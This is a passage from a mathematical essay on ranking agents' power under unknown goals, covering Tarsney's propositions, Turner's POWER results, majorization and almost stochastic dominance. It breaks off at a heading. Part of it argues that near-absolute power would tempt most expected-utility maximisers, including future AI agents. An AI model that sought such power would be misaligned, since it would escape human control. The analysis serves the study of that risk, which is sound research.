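Tarsney uses two states that give different kinds of power to prove that no complete ranking can work for every goal. Both states have three possible outcomes. In state A, described above, the agent can veto one outcome, which leaves the others with a probability of 1/2 each. In state B, the agent can instead raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, which leaves the others with 1/5 each. Neither set of lotteries includes the other, since A never gives an outcome more than 1/2 and B never gives one less than 1/5.

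| Goal | Utilities | Attainable value in A | Attainable value in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good outcome | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| One bad outcome | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |

An agent with one good outcome prefers the boost, because a veto can raise the probability of that outcome only to 1/2. An agent with one bad outcome prefers the veto, because a boost still leaves that outcome with a probability of 1/5. For a goal with utilities 1, u and 0, state A is worth (1 + u)/2 and state B is worth (3 + u)/5, so the agent prefers B if u is less than 1/3 and A if u is greater.

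Now suppose the prior gives probability 0.99 to goals very close to "one good outcome", where each outcome is equally likely to be the good one, and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over all possible goals. This prior meets all of Tarsney's conditions, and the agent chooses B with probability at least 0.99. If the prior instead gives the 0.99 to goals very close to "one bad outcome", where each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one, it still meets the conditions, but the agent chooses A with probability at least 0.99.

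A complete ranking must place A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A. The first option gives the wrong prediction under the first prior, and the second gives the wrong prediction under the second prior. This proves Proposition 5: no complete ranking exists such that, under every prior of this kind, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked state as the lower-ranked one, and strictly more likely when the ranking is strict. Tarsney's other relations, which allow us to relabel outcomes, cannot rank A and B either.

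The proof works for any number of outcomes n. A veto leaves each of the other outcomes with probability 1/(n − 1), and a boost raises one outcome to 3/(n + 2) while the others get 1/(n + 2) each. With 100 outcomes, an agent with one good outcome gets about 0.010 from the veto and 0.029 from the boost. An agent with one bad outcome gets 1 from the veto and about 0.990 from the boost.

A numerical measure of power can still rank the two states, but we can't infer from the ranking which one an unknown agent is likely to choose. One natural measure, which Tarsney mentions, is the average, over all sets of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent can give each set. With three outcomes there are eight sets, including the empty set and the set of all outcomes. The agent can give any single outcome a probability of up to 1/2 in A and 3/5 in B, and any pair of outcomes up to 1 in A and 4/5 in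 B. The averages are 0.6875 for A and 0.65 for B, so A ranks higher. Yet under the first prior, the agent almost always chooses B.

Tarsney explains the disagreement by how hard agents are to please. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants to make the few good ones more likely. Either kind of agent can be more common under a symmetric prior, because symmetry concerns only which outcomes are good, not how many.

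### Near-absolute power

The gaps in the ranking matter less when one option gives an agent almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can obtain every possible lottery, so no state ranks higher by inclusion. Few if any real agents could have such power, but expected utility changes only slightly when the available lotteries change slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

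For example, suppose in state C the agent can give any one outcome a probability of 0.98, with 0.01 for each of the others. By inclusion, C ranks above B. But the strict power order does not rank C and A, because an agent with one good outcome gets 0.98 in C and only 0.5 in A, while an agent with one bad outcome gets 0.99 in C and 1 in A. Even so, no agent with utilities between 0 and 1 would lose more than 0.01 by choosing C over A.

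Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless their prospects are already very good or the costs are very high. If future AI agents have a good chance of gaining this much power, the gaps in the ranking may do little to weaken the prediction that they will seek it. But in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive options, the ranking may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

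## States whose options are symmetric across outcomes

In state A the agent can veto any of the three outcomes, and in state B it can boost any of them, so each state's options are symmetric across outcomes. For states like these, the match with stochastic dominance becomes exact, because we can compare how good the agent's outcome is by its own standards, rather than which outcome it is.

Goals in this section are utility functions over final outcomes, as in Tarsney's decision trees. We can call a state symmetric if, for every lottery the agent can obtain in it, the agent can also obtain every lottery that gives the same probabilities to the outcomes in a different order.

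### Matching probabilities to outcomes

Suppose an agent in a symmetric state can assign the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three outcomes in any order, and the outcomes have utilities 1, 0.6 and 0. If it gives 0.3 to the best outcome and 0.5 to the second best, swapping these two probabilities raises its expected utility by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, the difference in utility times the difference in probability. When a better outcome has a lower probability than a worse one, swapping the two probabilities never lowers expected utility. Nathanson (2021), in *The Muirhead-Rado inequality, 1 Vector majorization and the permutohedron*, uses repeated swaps of this kind to prove the rearrangement inequality, which implies here that the agent maximizes expected utility by giving the largest probability to the best outcome, the next largest to the second best, and so on.

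A profile is a list of probabilities sorted from largest to smallest. State A has the profile (1/2, 1/2, 0) and state B has (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). In each state, the agent can assign these probabilities to the outcomes in any order or choose between orders at random, and it has no other options. Whatever its goal, an agent that acts optimally in B gets its best outcome with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5. The profile therefore gives the probability that an optimal agent gets its best outcome, its second-best, and so on.

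### Dominance over ranks

The following derivation shows when one such state serves every goal at least as well as another. Let u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₙ be the utilities of the n outcomes, from best to worst, and let dₖ = uₖ − uₖ₊₁ be the gap between neighbouring ranks. Let Pₖ be the sum of the k largest probabilities in the profile, which is the agent's chance of getting one of its k best outcomes. Compared with the worst outcome, the agent gains the gap dₖ whenever it gets one of its k best outcomes, so its attainable value is

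V = uₙ + P₁d₁ + P₂d₂ + … + Pₙ₋₁dₙ₋₁

This has the same form as the expected utility of a lottery over money, with "get one of the k best outcomes" as the thresholds and the gaps as the weights. Since the gaps are never negative, a state whose cumulative sums Pₖ are all at least as large as another's has at least as high an attainable value for every goal. Conversely, a goal that gives utility 1 to k outcomes and 0 to the rest has an attainable value of Pₖ, so a state that does at least as well for every goal cannot have a smaller sum for any k. One state therefore does at least as well as another for every goal exactly when the rank it obtains first-order dominates the other's, where a better rank counts as a higher amount.

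Mathematicians call this relation majorization. One list of numbers majorizes another with the same total if, after we sort both from largest to smallest, every cumulative sum of the first is at least as large as the corresponding sum of the second. Bairamov (2011), in *Majorization bounds for distribution function*, quotes the underlying inequality for sorted lists from a reference work by Marshall, Olkin and Arnold. *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* (2018) identifies majorization with stochastic dominance for lotteries in which lower-cost outcomes are at least as likely as higher-cost ones.

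*Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) explains majorization with a casino where gamblers can bet on any number of a game's outcomes. A gambler who bets on k outcomes does best to choose the k most likely, and then wins with probability Pₖ. A cautious casino owner prefers a game that gives gamblers a lower chance of winning for every k. An agent in a symmetric state is better off than the gambler because it can choose which outcomes are likely.

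The earlier match between states and lotteries was imperfect because goals have no natural order and an agent can adapt its policy to its goal. Here the ranks give an order, and adapting to a goal only reorders the same probabilities. The formula for V is also linear in the gaps, so the difference between two states' average attainable values depends on the prior over goals only through the average size of each gap.

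### Where symmetric states stand

If a passive agent gets each of n outcomes with probability 1/n, its state ranks below every symmetric state in which the agent has any influence, because the k largest probabilities in an uneven profile add up to more than k/n for every k < n. Absolute power ranks highest, since its profile (1, 0, …, 0) majorizes every other. An agent that can veto m outcomes and leaves the others equally likely gets each of the n − m best with probability 1/(n − m), so each further veto moves its state up the order, from the passive state towards absolute power.

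Majorization also agrees with inclusion. Nathanson proves Rado's theorem that one profile majorizes another exactly when the second is a mixture of reorderings of the first. The agent in A can therefore reproduce the passive agent's lottery by choosing its veto at random.

A symmetric state can also offer a choice between profiles. Suppose an agent in state D can use either the veto or the boost, but not both, while an agent in state E has only the profile (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), with cumulative sums 0.55, 0.90 and 1. Neither the veto nor the boost majorizes E's profile, because the veto's first sum is only 0.5 and the boost's second is only 0.8. D still ranks above E, because E's profile is the average of the other two. For every goal, E's value is therefore the average of the veto's and the boost's values, and an agent in D can choose whichever is higher.

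In general, one symmetric state ranks at least as high as another if and only if, for each profile of the second, some mixture of the first's profiles majorizes it. The argument for D and E shows that this condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because inclusion makes each of the second state's lotteries a mixture of reordered profiles of the first, and Nathanson proves that sorting lists before adding them never lowers the cumulative sums.

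With two outcomes, there is only one sum to compare, so any two symmetric states are ranked. *Nonparametric tests for stochastic dominance between linear combinations of risks* (2026) points out that majorization often leaves pairs of longer lists unranked.

### The gap formula for the veto and the boost

The first two cumulative sums are 0.5 and 1 in A and 0.6 and 0.8 in B. The differences, −0.1 and +0.2, have opposite signs, which is why the strict power order leaves the two states unranked. Multiplying them by the gaps gives A's lead for any particular goal:

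V(A) − V(B) = 0.2d₂ − 0.1d₁

Here d₁ is the utility gap between the best and second-best outcomes, and d₂ is the gap between the second-best and worst. The agent does at least as well in A as in B unless d₁ is more than twice d₂. For utilities 1, 0.9 and 0, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent does better in A by 0.17. For utilities 1, 0.1 and 0, the gaps are 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent does better in B by 0.07.

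Tarsney notes that one can calculate how likely an agent is to choose each option if the utilities are independent draws from the uniform distribution, but leaves such calculations to future research. In this case, the middle of the three draws is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two. The agent prefers B only if the middle draw falls in the lowest third of this range, so it chooses A with probability 2/3.

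Measuring the concentration of the probabilities with a single number would hide this dependence on the goal. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* notes that people usually measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy instead of majorization. Entropy is lower for more concentrated distributions and never contradicts majorization, but it also ranks pairs that majorization does not. The veto's profile has an entropy of 1 bit and the boost's about 1.37 bits, so by this measure A gives the agent more control, although an agent with one good outcome would prefer B.

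### Agents that are easy to please

For lotteries over money, second-order dominance considers only utility functions that never put more weight on a higher threshold than on a lower one. For ranks, the matching condition is that the gaps in utility never grow toward the top, so d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ dₙ₋₁. Such an agent cares at least as much about avoiding its worst outcome as about any other step up in rank. This is one way to make precise Tarsney's idea of an agent that is easy to please. Tarsney describes that agent as finding most outcomes nearly ideal, which does not require the gaps to shrink at every step.

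With three outcomes, all these agents prefer A, because d₁ is at most d₂ and so A's lead of 0.2d₂ − 0.1d₁ is at least 0.1d₂. As with money, we can check this by adding up the differences from the lowest threshold upward. The running totals are 0.2 and then 0.1. Neither is negative, so A ranks above B in the second order.

This ranking depends on the number of outcomes. In Tarsney's version with n outcomes, the veto gives the agent one of its k best outcomes with probability k/(n − 1), and the boost does so with probability (k + 2)/(n + 2), for any k below n. The difference is

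(3k − 2(n − 1)) / ((n − 1)(n + 2))

The table shows the numerators and their running totals. The totals are in reverse order because they start from the lowest threshold, which is avoiding the worst outcome.

| Number of outcomes | Veto minus boost, from k = 1 to k = n − 1 | Running totals, from k = n − 1 to k = 1 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1/10 |
| 4 | −3, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 0 | 1/18 |
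| 5 | −5, −2, 1, 4 | 4, 5, 3, −2 | 1/28 |

With four outcomes, the second order still ranks the veto above the boost, but the last total is zero, so an agent with evenly spaced utilities is indifferent. With five outcomes, the last total is negative, so the second order no longer ranks the veto above the boost. An agent with utilities 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 gets 0.625 from the veto and about 0.643 from the boost. The second order doesn't rank the boost above the veto either, because an agent with only one bad outcome still prefers the veto.

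A further derivation explains the change. Scale the utilities so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0, and let m be their average over all n outcomes. The veto is worth nm/(n − 1), because it spreads the probability evenly over all outcomes except the worst. The boost is worth (nm + 2)/(n + 2), because it counts the best outcome three times. The veto is therefore better exactly when

m > 2(n − 1)/(3n)

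This threshold is 4/9 for three outcomes, 1/2 for four and 8/15 for five, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of outcomes grows. If the gaps shrink toward the top, the utilities are at least as high as evenly spaced ones, so m is at least 1/2. The second order therefore ranks the veto above the boost with three or four outcomes, but not with five or more. If the gaps grow toward the top, m is at most 1/2, so with five or more outcomes every such agent prefers the boost.

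### Relabelling outcomes when states are not symmetric

Tarsney also compares states that are not symmetric, using the idea that power should not depend on which particular outcomes an agent can influence. Under permuted inclusion, one state ranks at least as high as another if we can relabel the outcomes in the second state's lotteries so that the first state offers every resulting lottery. Permuted interiority extends interiority in the same way. For two symmetric states, these relations add nothing to ordinary inclusion and interiority, because relabelling leaves each state's set of lotteries unchanged.

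Proposition 3 states that an agent with an unknown goal is at least as likely to choose the state ranked higher by permuted inclusion as the lower-ranked one. The two choices can be equally likely, even if the higher-ranked state offers extra lotteries. In Tarsney's example, one state offers only the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while the other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the state with two lotteries ranks strictly higher. But the agent chooses that state only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, and the opposite preference is equally likely.

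Proposition 4 states that permuted interiority makes the higher-ranked state more likely. Some goals make the lower-ranked state exactly as good as its relabelled copy. For these goals, the higher-ranked state is better than both, because it offers small improvements on the copy. It is still better for nearby goals that slightly favour the lower-ranked state over its copy, and these nearby goals are what make it more likely.

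Tarsney states both propositions for any relabelling, but they hold in general only if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs or leaves them in place. After a swap, every goal for which a state is better than its copy has a counterpart, with the same utilities swapped, for which the copy is better. Under a symmetric prior, the two goals are equally likely. This argument fails if the relabelling cycles three outcomes. Take the lottery (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and its relabelled copy (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). The original is better for an agent that wants only the first outcome or only the second, while the copy is better for an agent that wants only the third. If nearly all the prior lies close to these three goals, with equal weight near each, the agent chooses the original almost two-thirds of the time, although permuted inclusion ranks the two as equal. Proposition 4 fails in the same way if we let the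 agent adjust the copy's probabilities very slightly.

Turner and colleagues allow only pairwise swaps when they look for a copy of one state's options in another's. To compare the POWER of two states, they relabel a prior over goals in every possible way and count how many of the resulting priors favour each state. They prove that if one state's visit distributions include such a copy of another's, at least as many of these priors favour the first state as the second, whatever the original prior. For example, suppose the original prior rewards only the dead end. Relabelling it gives eight priors, each of which rewards one state. The kitchen has more POWER than the dead end under the two priors that reward the kitchen or the library, the dead end has more under the one that rewards the dead end, and they tie under the other five.

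*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this kind of counting to agents that do not choose optimally. Counting gives every relabelling equal weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the relabelled priors may be more likely than others.

### Why few states are symmetric

Small departures from symmetry need not change a ranking. Suppose a weaker boost raises one outcome to only 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/4 each. The cumulative sums of the boost in state B are larger by 0.1 and 0.05, so with utilities scaled from 0 to 1, B's expected utility is higher by at least 0.05. If the agent in B could raise the third outcome only to 0.56, with 0.22 for each of the others, it would lose at most 0.04 in expected utility for any goal, and B would still rank higher. But if it couldn't boost the third outcome at all, an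 agent that wanted only that outcome would prefer the weaker boost.

Symmetry also depends on how we list the outcomes. Suppose the third outcome in state A has two versions that some goals distinguish, and a coin toss that the agent cannot influence decides between them. The agent can still give the first outcome a probability of 1/2, but it can give each version of the third only 1/4. The state is no longer symmetric, although the agent's abilities have not changed.

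Real abilities usually work for some outcomes and not for others. Turner and colleagues say that the symmetries their results need at every discount rate are hard to satisfy, and that irregular chance events can also prevent sets of long-run options from matching. In Oberman's example, one person is wealthy but housebound and the other is poor but mobile. Neither is in a symmetric position, so we cannot compare them by the ranks of the outcomes they would obtain.

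## Almost stochastic dominance and the preferences it leaves out

The wealthy but housebound person and the poor but mobile one remain unranked because each does better for some goals. First-order dominance leaves a sure dollar and a 99% chance of a million dollars unranked for the same kind of reason. Leshno and Levy introduced almost stochastic dominance to address this second problem. It ranks one lottery above another if the violations of dominance are small compared with the total difference between them.

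### The violation ratio

Let X and Y again be lotteries with distribution functions F and G. At some thresholds X has the better chance of paying more, so F lies below G, and at others it has the worse chance, so F lies above G. Let B be the total area between the two curves where X does better, and A the total area where it does worse. The violation ratio of X over Y is

A / (A + B)

X almost dominates Y in the first order, with tolerance ε < 1/2, if this ratio is at most ε. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) calls the smallest such tolerance, which is the ratio itself, the "minimum violation ratio".

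In the example with the sure dollar, X is the lottery over nothing and a million dollars.

| Threshold x | Chance that the lottery pays more than x | Chance that the sure dollar pays more than x | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 up to 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 against the lottery |
| from 1 up to 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0 | 989,999.01 for the lottery |

The violation ratio is 0.01/989,999.02, or about 1 in 100 million. Leshno and Levy also give an equivalent definition, in which X almost dominates Y if a small enough change to X would make it dominate outright. Here, the lottery would dominate if it paid one dollar instead of nothing, which adds one cent to its average payout.

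Setting u(x) = x in the threshold identity shows that the mean of X exceeds the mean of Y by B − A, so the violation ratio is below 1/2 exactly when X has the higher mean. Swapping the lotteries swaps A and B, so a ratio of 0.2 becomes 0.8. Two different lotteries therefore cannot each almost dominate the other. Song and Sun (2023), in *Almost Dominance*, prove the corresponding rule for Lorenz curves, which economists use to compare income inequality.

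### Which utility functions have to agree

Almost dominance would be of little interest if it only measured areas. Leshno and Levy's theorem connects it to preferences. For a given increasing utility function, let M be the largest marginal utility at any amount and m the smallest. For each tolerance ε, consider the class of functions that satisfy

M ≤ (1/ε − 1) m

With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the most valuable dollar can be worth at most nine times as much as the least valuable. By the theorem, X almost dominates Y with tolerance ε exactly when every utility function in this class gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y.

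To prove it, we can start again from the threshold identity, which gives

E u(X) − E u(Y) = ∫ u′(x) [G(x) − F(x)] dx

The marginal utilities are weights on the thresholds. The worst case for X puts the largest weight, M, on every threshold where X does worse and the smallest, m, on every threshold where it does better. The difference in expected utility is therefore at least mB − MA. If the violation ratio is at most ε, then B ≥ (1/ε − 1)A. Every function in the class satisfies M ≤ m(1/ε − 1), so MA ≤ m(1/ε − 1)A ≤ mB, and the difference cannot be negative.

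For the converse, suppose the violation ratio is greater than ε, so that B is less than (1/ε − 1)A. Take a utility function with a marginal utility of 1/ε − 1 where X does worse and 1 everywhere else. This function is in the class, and it gives X an advantage of B − (1/ε − 1)A, which is negative. (The function has kinks, but we can round them off slightly without changing the sign.)

For the lottery and the sure dollar, B/A is about 99 million. Anyone who values their most valuable dollar at most 99 million times as much as their least valuable one will choose the lottery. The capped utility function that ranked the sure dollar higher is outside the class for every tolerance, because its smallest marginal utility is zero.

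The theorem also implies that almost dominance with a fixed tolerance is a partial order, which is hard to see from the areas alone. If everyone in the class weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they all weakly prefer X to Z.

### From dominance to a comparison of means

| Tolerance ε | Largest allowed ratio of marginal utilities |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 |

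A smaller tolerance requires more people to agree, so it ranks fewer pairs. Leshno and Levy show that X almost dominates Y at every positive tolerance exactly when X dominates Y in the ordinary first-order sense, because zero is the only violation ratio below every positive number. As the tolerance approaches 1/2, the allowed ratio of highest to lowest marginal utility approaches 1. This leaves only utility functions that value every dollar equally, so the order becomes a comparison of means.

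Between these limits, almost dominance can miss comparisons that second-order dominance makes. For example, second-order dominance ranks the earlier lottery, which pays $1 or $3, above the same lottery with added noise. But the two have equal means, so the violation ratio is 1/2 and almost dominance can't rank them at any allowed tolerance. To use what we know about risk aversion as well, we need an almost version of second-order dominance.

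### Why the first second-order version failed

Leshno and Levy's second-order version requires X to have at least as high a mean as Y, and it counts fewer violations. Let T(t) again be the running total of G − F up to t. A threshold t counts as a violation only if X does worse there and T(t) is negative. The violation ratio is the area between F and G over these thresholds, divided by the total area A + B as before.

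Leshno and Levy claimed that this condition, too, holds exactly when every utility function in a certain class agrees. The class contains the increasing, concave functions for which the largest value of −u″(x), the rate at which marginal utility falls, is at most 1/ε − 1 times the smallest.

*Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample. X pays $2 with probability 3/4 and otherwise $5, and Y pays $1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise $3. The mean of X is $2.75 and the mean of Y is $2.50.

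| Threshold x | Chance that X pays more than x | Chance that Y pays more than x | Difference | Running total, T, at the end of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 up to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| from 1 up to 2 | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 | 1/4 |
| from 2 up to 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| from 3 up to 5 | 1/4 | 0 | +1/4 | 1/4 |

X does worse at thresholds between $2 and $3, but the running total only becomes negative at $2.50. The violation area is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The total area is 5/4, so the ratio is 1/5. According to the claimed theorem, X should be at least as good for everyone whose largest rate of fall is at most four times the smallest.

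One person in the class has a marginal utility that starts at 10.5. It falls by 1 per dollar up to $2.50, by 4 per dollar from there to $4, and by 1 per dollar from $4 to $5, where it reaches 1. This person's expected utility is nevertheless higher from Y (about 22.47) than from X (about 22.28), by exactly 3/16.

The reason for the failure is visible in the formula that we used for ordinary second-order dominance. If b is the highest amount, here $5, then

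E u(X) − E u(Y) = u′(b) T(b) + ∫ (−u″(t)) T(t) dt

The rate of fall multiplies the running total T. Leshno and Levy limited this rate but measured violations by the areas between F and G. In the example, T encloses an area of 3/16 above zero up to $2.50, 3/16 below zero from $2.50 to $4, and 1/8 above zero from $4 to $5. The formula gives 1/4 + 3/16 − 4 × 3/16 + 1/8 = −3/16. T stays negative until $4, although X is already doing better than Y from $3 on. The original definition does not count the stretch from $3 to $4 as a violation.

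Tzeng and colleagues instead define the violation ratio as the area where T is below zero, divided by the total area between T and zero. X must still have at least as high a mean. The proof is the same as for the first-order theorem, except that T replaces G − F and the rate at which marginal utility falls replaces marginal utility. The remaining term, u′(b)T(b), cannot be negative, because T(b) is the difference in means.

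The condition on the means is also necessary, because adding a large constant to someone's marginal utility makes the difference in means decisive without changing how fast marginal utility falls. In the counterexample, the corrected ratio is (3/16)/(1/2) = 3/8, so the largest rate of fall can be at most 5/3 times the smallest. For the person who prefers Y, the largest rate is 4 times the smallest, so they are no longer in the class.

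### Two properties that are hard to combine

Ordinary first-order dominance implies second-order dominance. *A Note on Almost Stochastic Dominance* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) shows that almost dominance loses this property under the corrected definitions.

Their example compares an equal chance of 0 or 1 with a sure payment of 1/3. The lottery's chance of paying more than a given threshold is 1/2 lower than the sure payment's for thresholds below 1/3, and 1/2 higher for thresholds from 1/3 to 1. The areas of these differences are 1/6 and 1/3, so the first-order violation ratio is 1/3 and the lottery almost dominates. The second-order test uses the running total of the differences, which falls to −1/6 at 1/3, returns to zero at 2/3 and ends at +1/6. Its area is 1/18 below zero and 1/36 above, so the second-order ratio is 2/3. This exceeds the limit of 1/2, so the lottery does not almost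 dominate at second order.

The utility function u(x) = 2x − x² shows what went wrong. Its expected utility is 1/2 for the lottery and 5/9 for the sure payment. Its marginal utility falls from 2 to 0 at a constant rate, so the function belongs to the corrected second-order class for every tolerance. But because its marginal utility reaches zero, the first-order class excludes it for every tolerance. Assuming risk aversion should shrink the group of people who have to agree, yet here the second-order group includes someone who was not in the first-order group.

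Leshno and Levy's original second-order almost dominance follows from first-order almost dominance, since its definition includes only some of the same violations. Guo and colleagues conclude that one has to choose between the original definition, which preserves this link between the orders, and the corrected one, which preserves the link to expected utility instead.

In *Generalized Almost Stochastic Dominance*, Tsetlin, Winkler and colleagues (2015) avoid this choice by starting from the utility functions. Their second-order class limits both the ratio of marginal utilities and the ratio of the rates at which marginal utility falls. Every function in this class also meets the first-order limit, so almost first-order dominance implies almost second-order dominance.

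The simplest case drops the limit on the rates of fall and keeps only risk aversion and the limit on marginal utilities. To derive its condition, let K be the largest allowed ratio of marginal utilities, and scale u so that the smallest marginal utility is 1. Each marginal utility is then 1 plus an excess between 0 and K − 1, and risk aversion means the excess never rises with the amount. The constant part contributes the difference in means, T(b), to the advantage of X. The excess corresponds to a mixture of capped utility functions, and the one capped at t contributes T(t).

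Let D be the furthest that the running total falls below zero. The excess then costs X at most (K − 1)D, and it costs exactly this much for someone whose marginal utility is K up to the worst point and 1 beyond it. So everyone in the class agrees that X is at least as good exactly when

(K − 1) D ≤ T(b)

For the lottery over 0 and 1, D and T(b) are both 1/6, so K can be at most 2. This is the same limit as in the first order, where B/A is also 2, and the conflict disappears. In other cases, assuming risk aversion raises the limit. In the earlier pair, one lottery pays $9, $15, $30 or $1,000,000 and the other pays $5, $20, $25 or $30. In the first order, everyone with a ratio of marginal utilities up to about 200,000 prefers the first lottery. For risk-averse people, the first lottery's advantage between $5 and $9 offsets most of its disadvantage between $15 and $20, so D is only 0.25. T(b)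 is 249,993.5, and the limit rises to about 1,000,000.

| Second-order version | Matches its class of utility functions | Follows from first-order almost dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Leshno and Levy | no | yes |
| Tzeng and colleagues | yes | no |
| Tsetlin and colleagues | yes | yes |

Luo and Tan (2020), in *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers*, object that existing second-order versions do not exclude extremely risk-averse people. The function 2x − x² is again an example under the corrected definition. Its risk aversion, by the common measure −u″/u′, is 1/(1 − x), which grows without limit as x approaches 1. Luo and Tan propose a condition that can exclude such functions. It has a simple formula that relates violations of dominance to the difference in means, and the means and variances alone are sometimes enough to establish it.

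That would make it easier to use, and difficulty of use has been a weakness of the whole approach. *Tractable Almost Stochastic Dominance* (2012) calls the original version computationally prohibitive for tasks such as finding a portfolio that dominates a given benchmark. Tsetlin and colleagues wrote three years later that almost dominance was a promising idea but had "not caught on in practice". They blamed the difficulty of implementing it and mismatches between the conditions and their classes of utility functions.

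### Does "most" mean most people?

Leshno and Levy's theorem shows that everyone whose marginal utilities stay within a certain ratio will agree with their order. They describe this as the preference of "most" decision makers, but the theorem doesn't establish how many people, or what share of all utility functions, meet the condition. Whether most people do is an empirical question that experiments can help to settle, and Leshno and Levy acknowledge that the choice of ε is subjective.

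The class excludes some preferences that are ordinary in economics. Leshno and Levy point out that it excludes the logarithm on the range from 0 to 1. The marginal utility of log x is 1/x, which grows without limit near zero, so the logarithm is excluded however small the positive tolerance is. The square root is excluded for the same reason.

Someone outside the class may still agree with the ranking. A person with square-root utility gets 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 from the chance of a million dollars and 1 from the sure dollar, and so chooses the lottery. The theorem doesn't cover this person because its limit has to be strict enough that the ranking holds even for the worst arrangement of marginal utilities within it.

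In other cases, people outside the class do disagree. Leshno and Levy apply almost dominance to a dispute about whether investors with a long horizon should hold more stocks. In their example, the violation ratio of stocks over bonds approaches zero as the number of years grows, so a growing class of investors prefers stocks. But if yearly returns are independent and identically distributed, an investor with logarithmic utility who invests everything and prefers bonds for one year also prefers them for fifty. Returns multiply from year to year, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the expected utility of n years is n times that of one year. By the theorem, this investor stays outside the class at every horizon. Leshno and Levy call such preferences extreme, but say that this judgement is rather subjective.

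Almost dominance is also too easy to satisfy when the tolerance is large. Any lottery with a higher mean has a violation ratio below 1/2, so a difference of one cent in the means is enough for almost dominance at some allowed tolerance. *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost* (Guo, Wong and Zhu, 2013) therefore recommends fixing a much lower limit in advance, for example 5%.

A low limit does not solve the whole problem. Suppose one option is a sure million dollars, and the other is a lottery that pays a trillion dollars with probability 0.001 and otherwise one dollar. The lottery's chance of exceeding a threshold is 0.999 lower for thresholds between one dollar and a million, and 0.001 higher for thresholds between a million and a trillion. The corresponding areas are about 999,000 and 1 billion. The lottery thus almost dominates the sure million, with a violation ratio of about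 0.1%, far below 5%.

Yet most people would probably take the million. If we set the utility of one dollar to zero, the lottery is better only for someone who values a trillion dollars more than 1,000 times as much as a million. The violation ratio is small because the prize is enormous, and a large enough prize can make the ratio small however likely the lottery is to miss it. The same definition seemed to match nearly everyone's preference between the sure dollar and the million-dollar lottery, but here, even with a strict tolerance, it appears to match only a minority's.

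The result also depends on how we measure the outcomes. Suppose we count the zeros in each amount, so that one dollar, a million and a trillion become 0, 6 and 12. The area against the lottery is now 0.999 × 6 = 5.994, and the area in its favour is 0.001 × 6 = 0.006. The lottery's violation ratio is therefore 0.999, and the sure million's is 0.001. At a tolerance of 0.001, the sure million now almost dominates the lottery. First-order dominance would not change, because it uses only the order of the outcomes. Almost dominance limits how much marginal utility per unit can vary, so it depends on whether the unit is a dollar or a tenfold increase in wealth.

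One response is to say more openly whose preferences count. Hu and Stepanyan (2018), in *Reference-Based Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization*, begin with an estimate of a particular person's utility function and require agreement only among functions close to it. Distance here is the root mean square difference between two functions, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. In their example, Hannah can have a penny for certain or a 99% chance of two dollars, and her estimated utility is the square root of half the amount in dollars. A risk-averse person could still prefer the penny if their utility function rose almost to its maximum within the first cent.

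Hu and Stepanyan calculate that any risk-averse person whose utility function is within a distance of 0.398 from Hannah's would prefer the lottery. If the distance weights all amounts equally, no increasing, concave function is more than about 0.408 from hers, so the estimate of her utility function could be wrong by nearly as much as risk aversion allows without changing the preference. This class is centred on her estimated function, the square root, which Leshno and Levy's class excludes at every tolerance.

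## Almost-dominance between states: how far the prior over goals can move

Leshno and Levy's theorem shows how far people's marginal utilities can vary before someone disagrees with the ranking of two lotteries. Marginal utilities are weights on thresholds, and a prior over goals is a set of weights on goals, so the theorem also applies to states. There it shows how far the prior can change before a ranking by average attainable value reverses.

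### The violation ratio of two states

We start with a base prior, which is a first estimate of how likely or how important each goal is. For each goal, let g be the attainable value of state s minus that of state s′. Let P be the average gain from being in s instead of s′, where goals that favour s′ count as zero. Let N be the average loss, where goals that favour s count as zero. The violation ratio of s over s′ is

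N / (N + P)

The denominator is the average of |g|. The difference P − N is the average attainable value from s minus that from the other state, so the ratio is below 1/2 exactly when s has the higher average under the base prior.

With independent uniform rewards as the base prior and attainable values normalised as in POWER, the kitchen's value is the larger of two draws and the dead end's is a third draw. The chance that both of the kitchen's draws fall below t while the dead end's falls above it is t²(1 − t). Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the average amount by which the dead end is better, N = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The chance of the reverse is (1 − t²)t, which integrates to P = 1/4. The violation ratio of the kitchen over the dead end is N/(N + P) = 1/4.

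### The theorem for states

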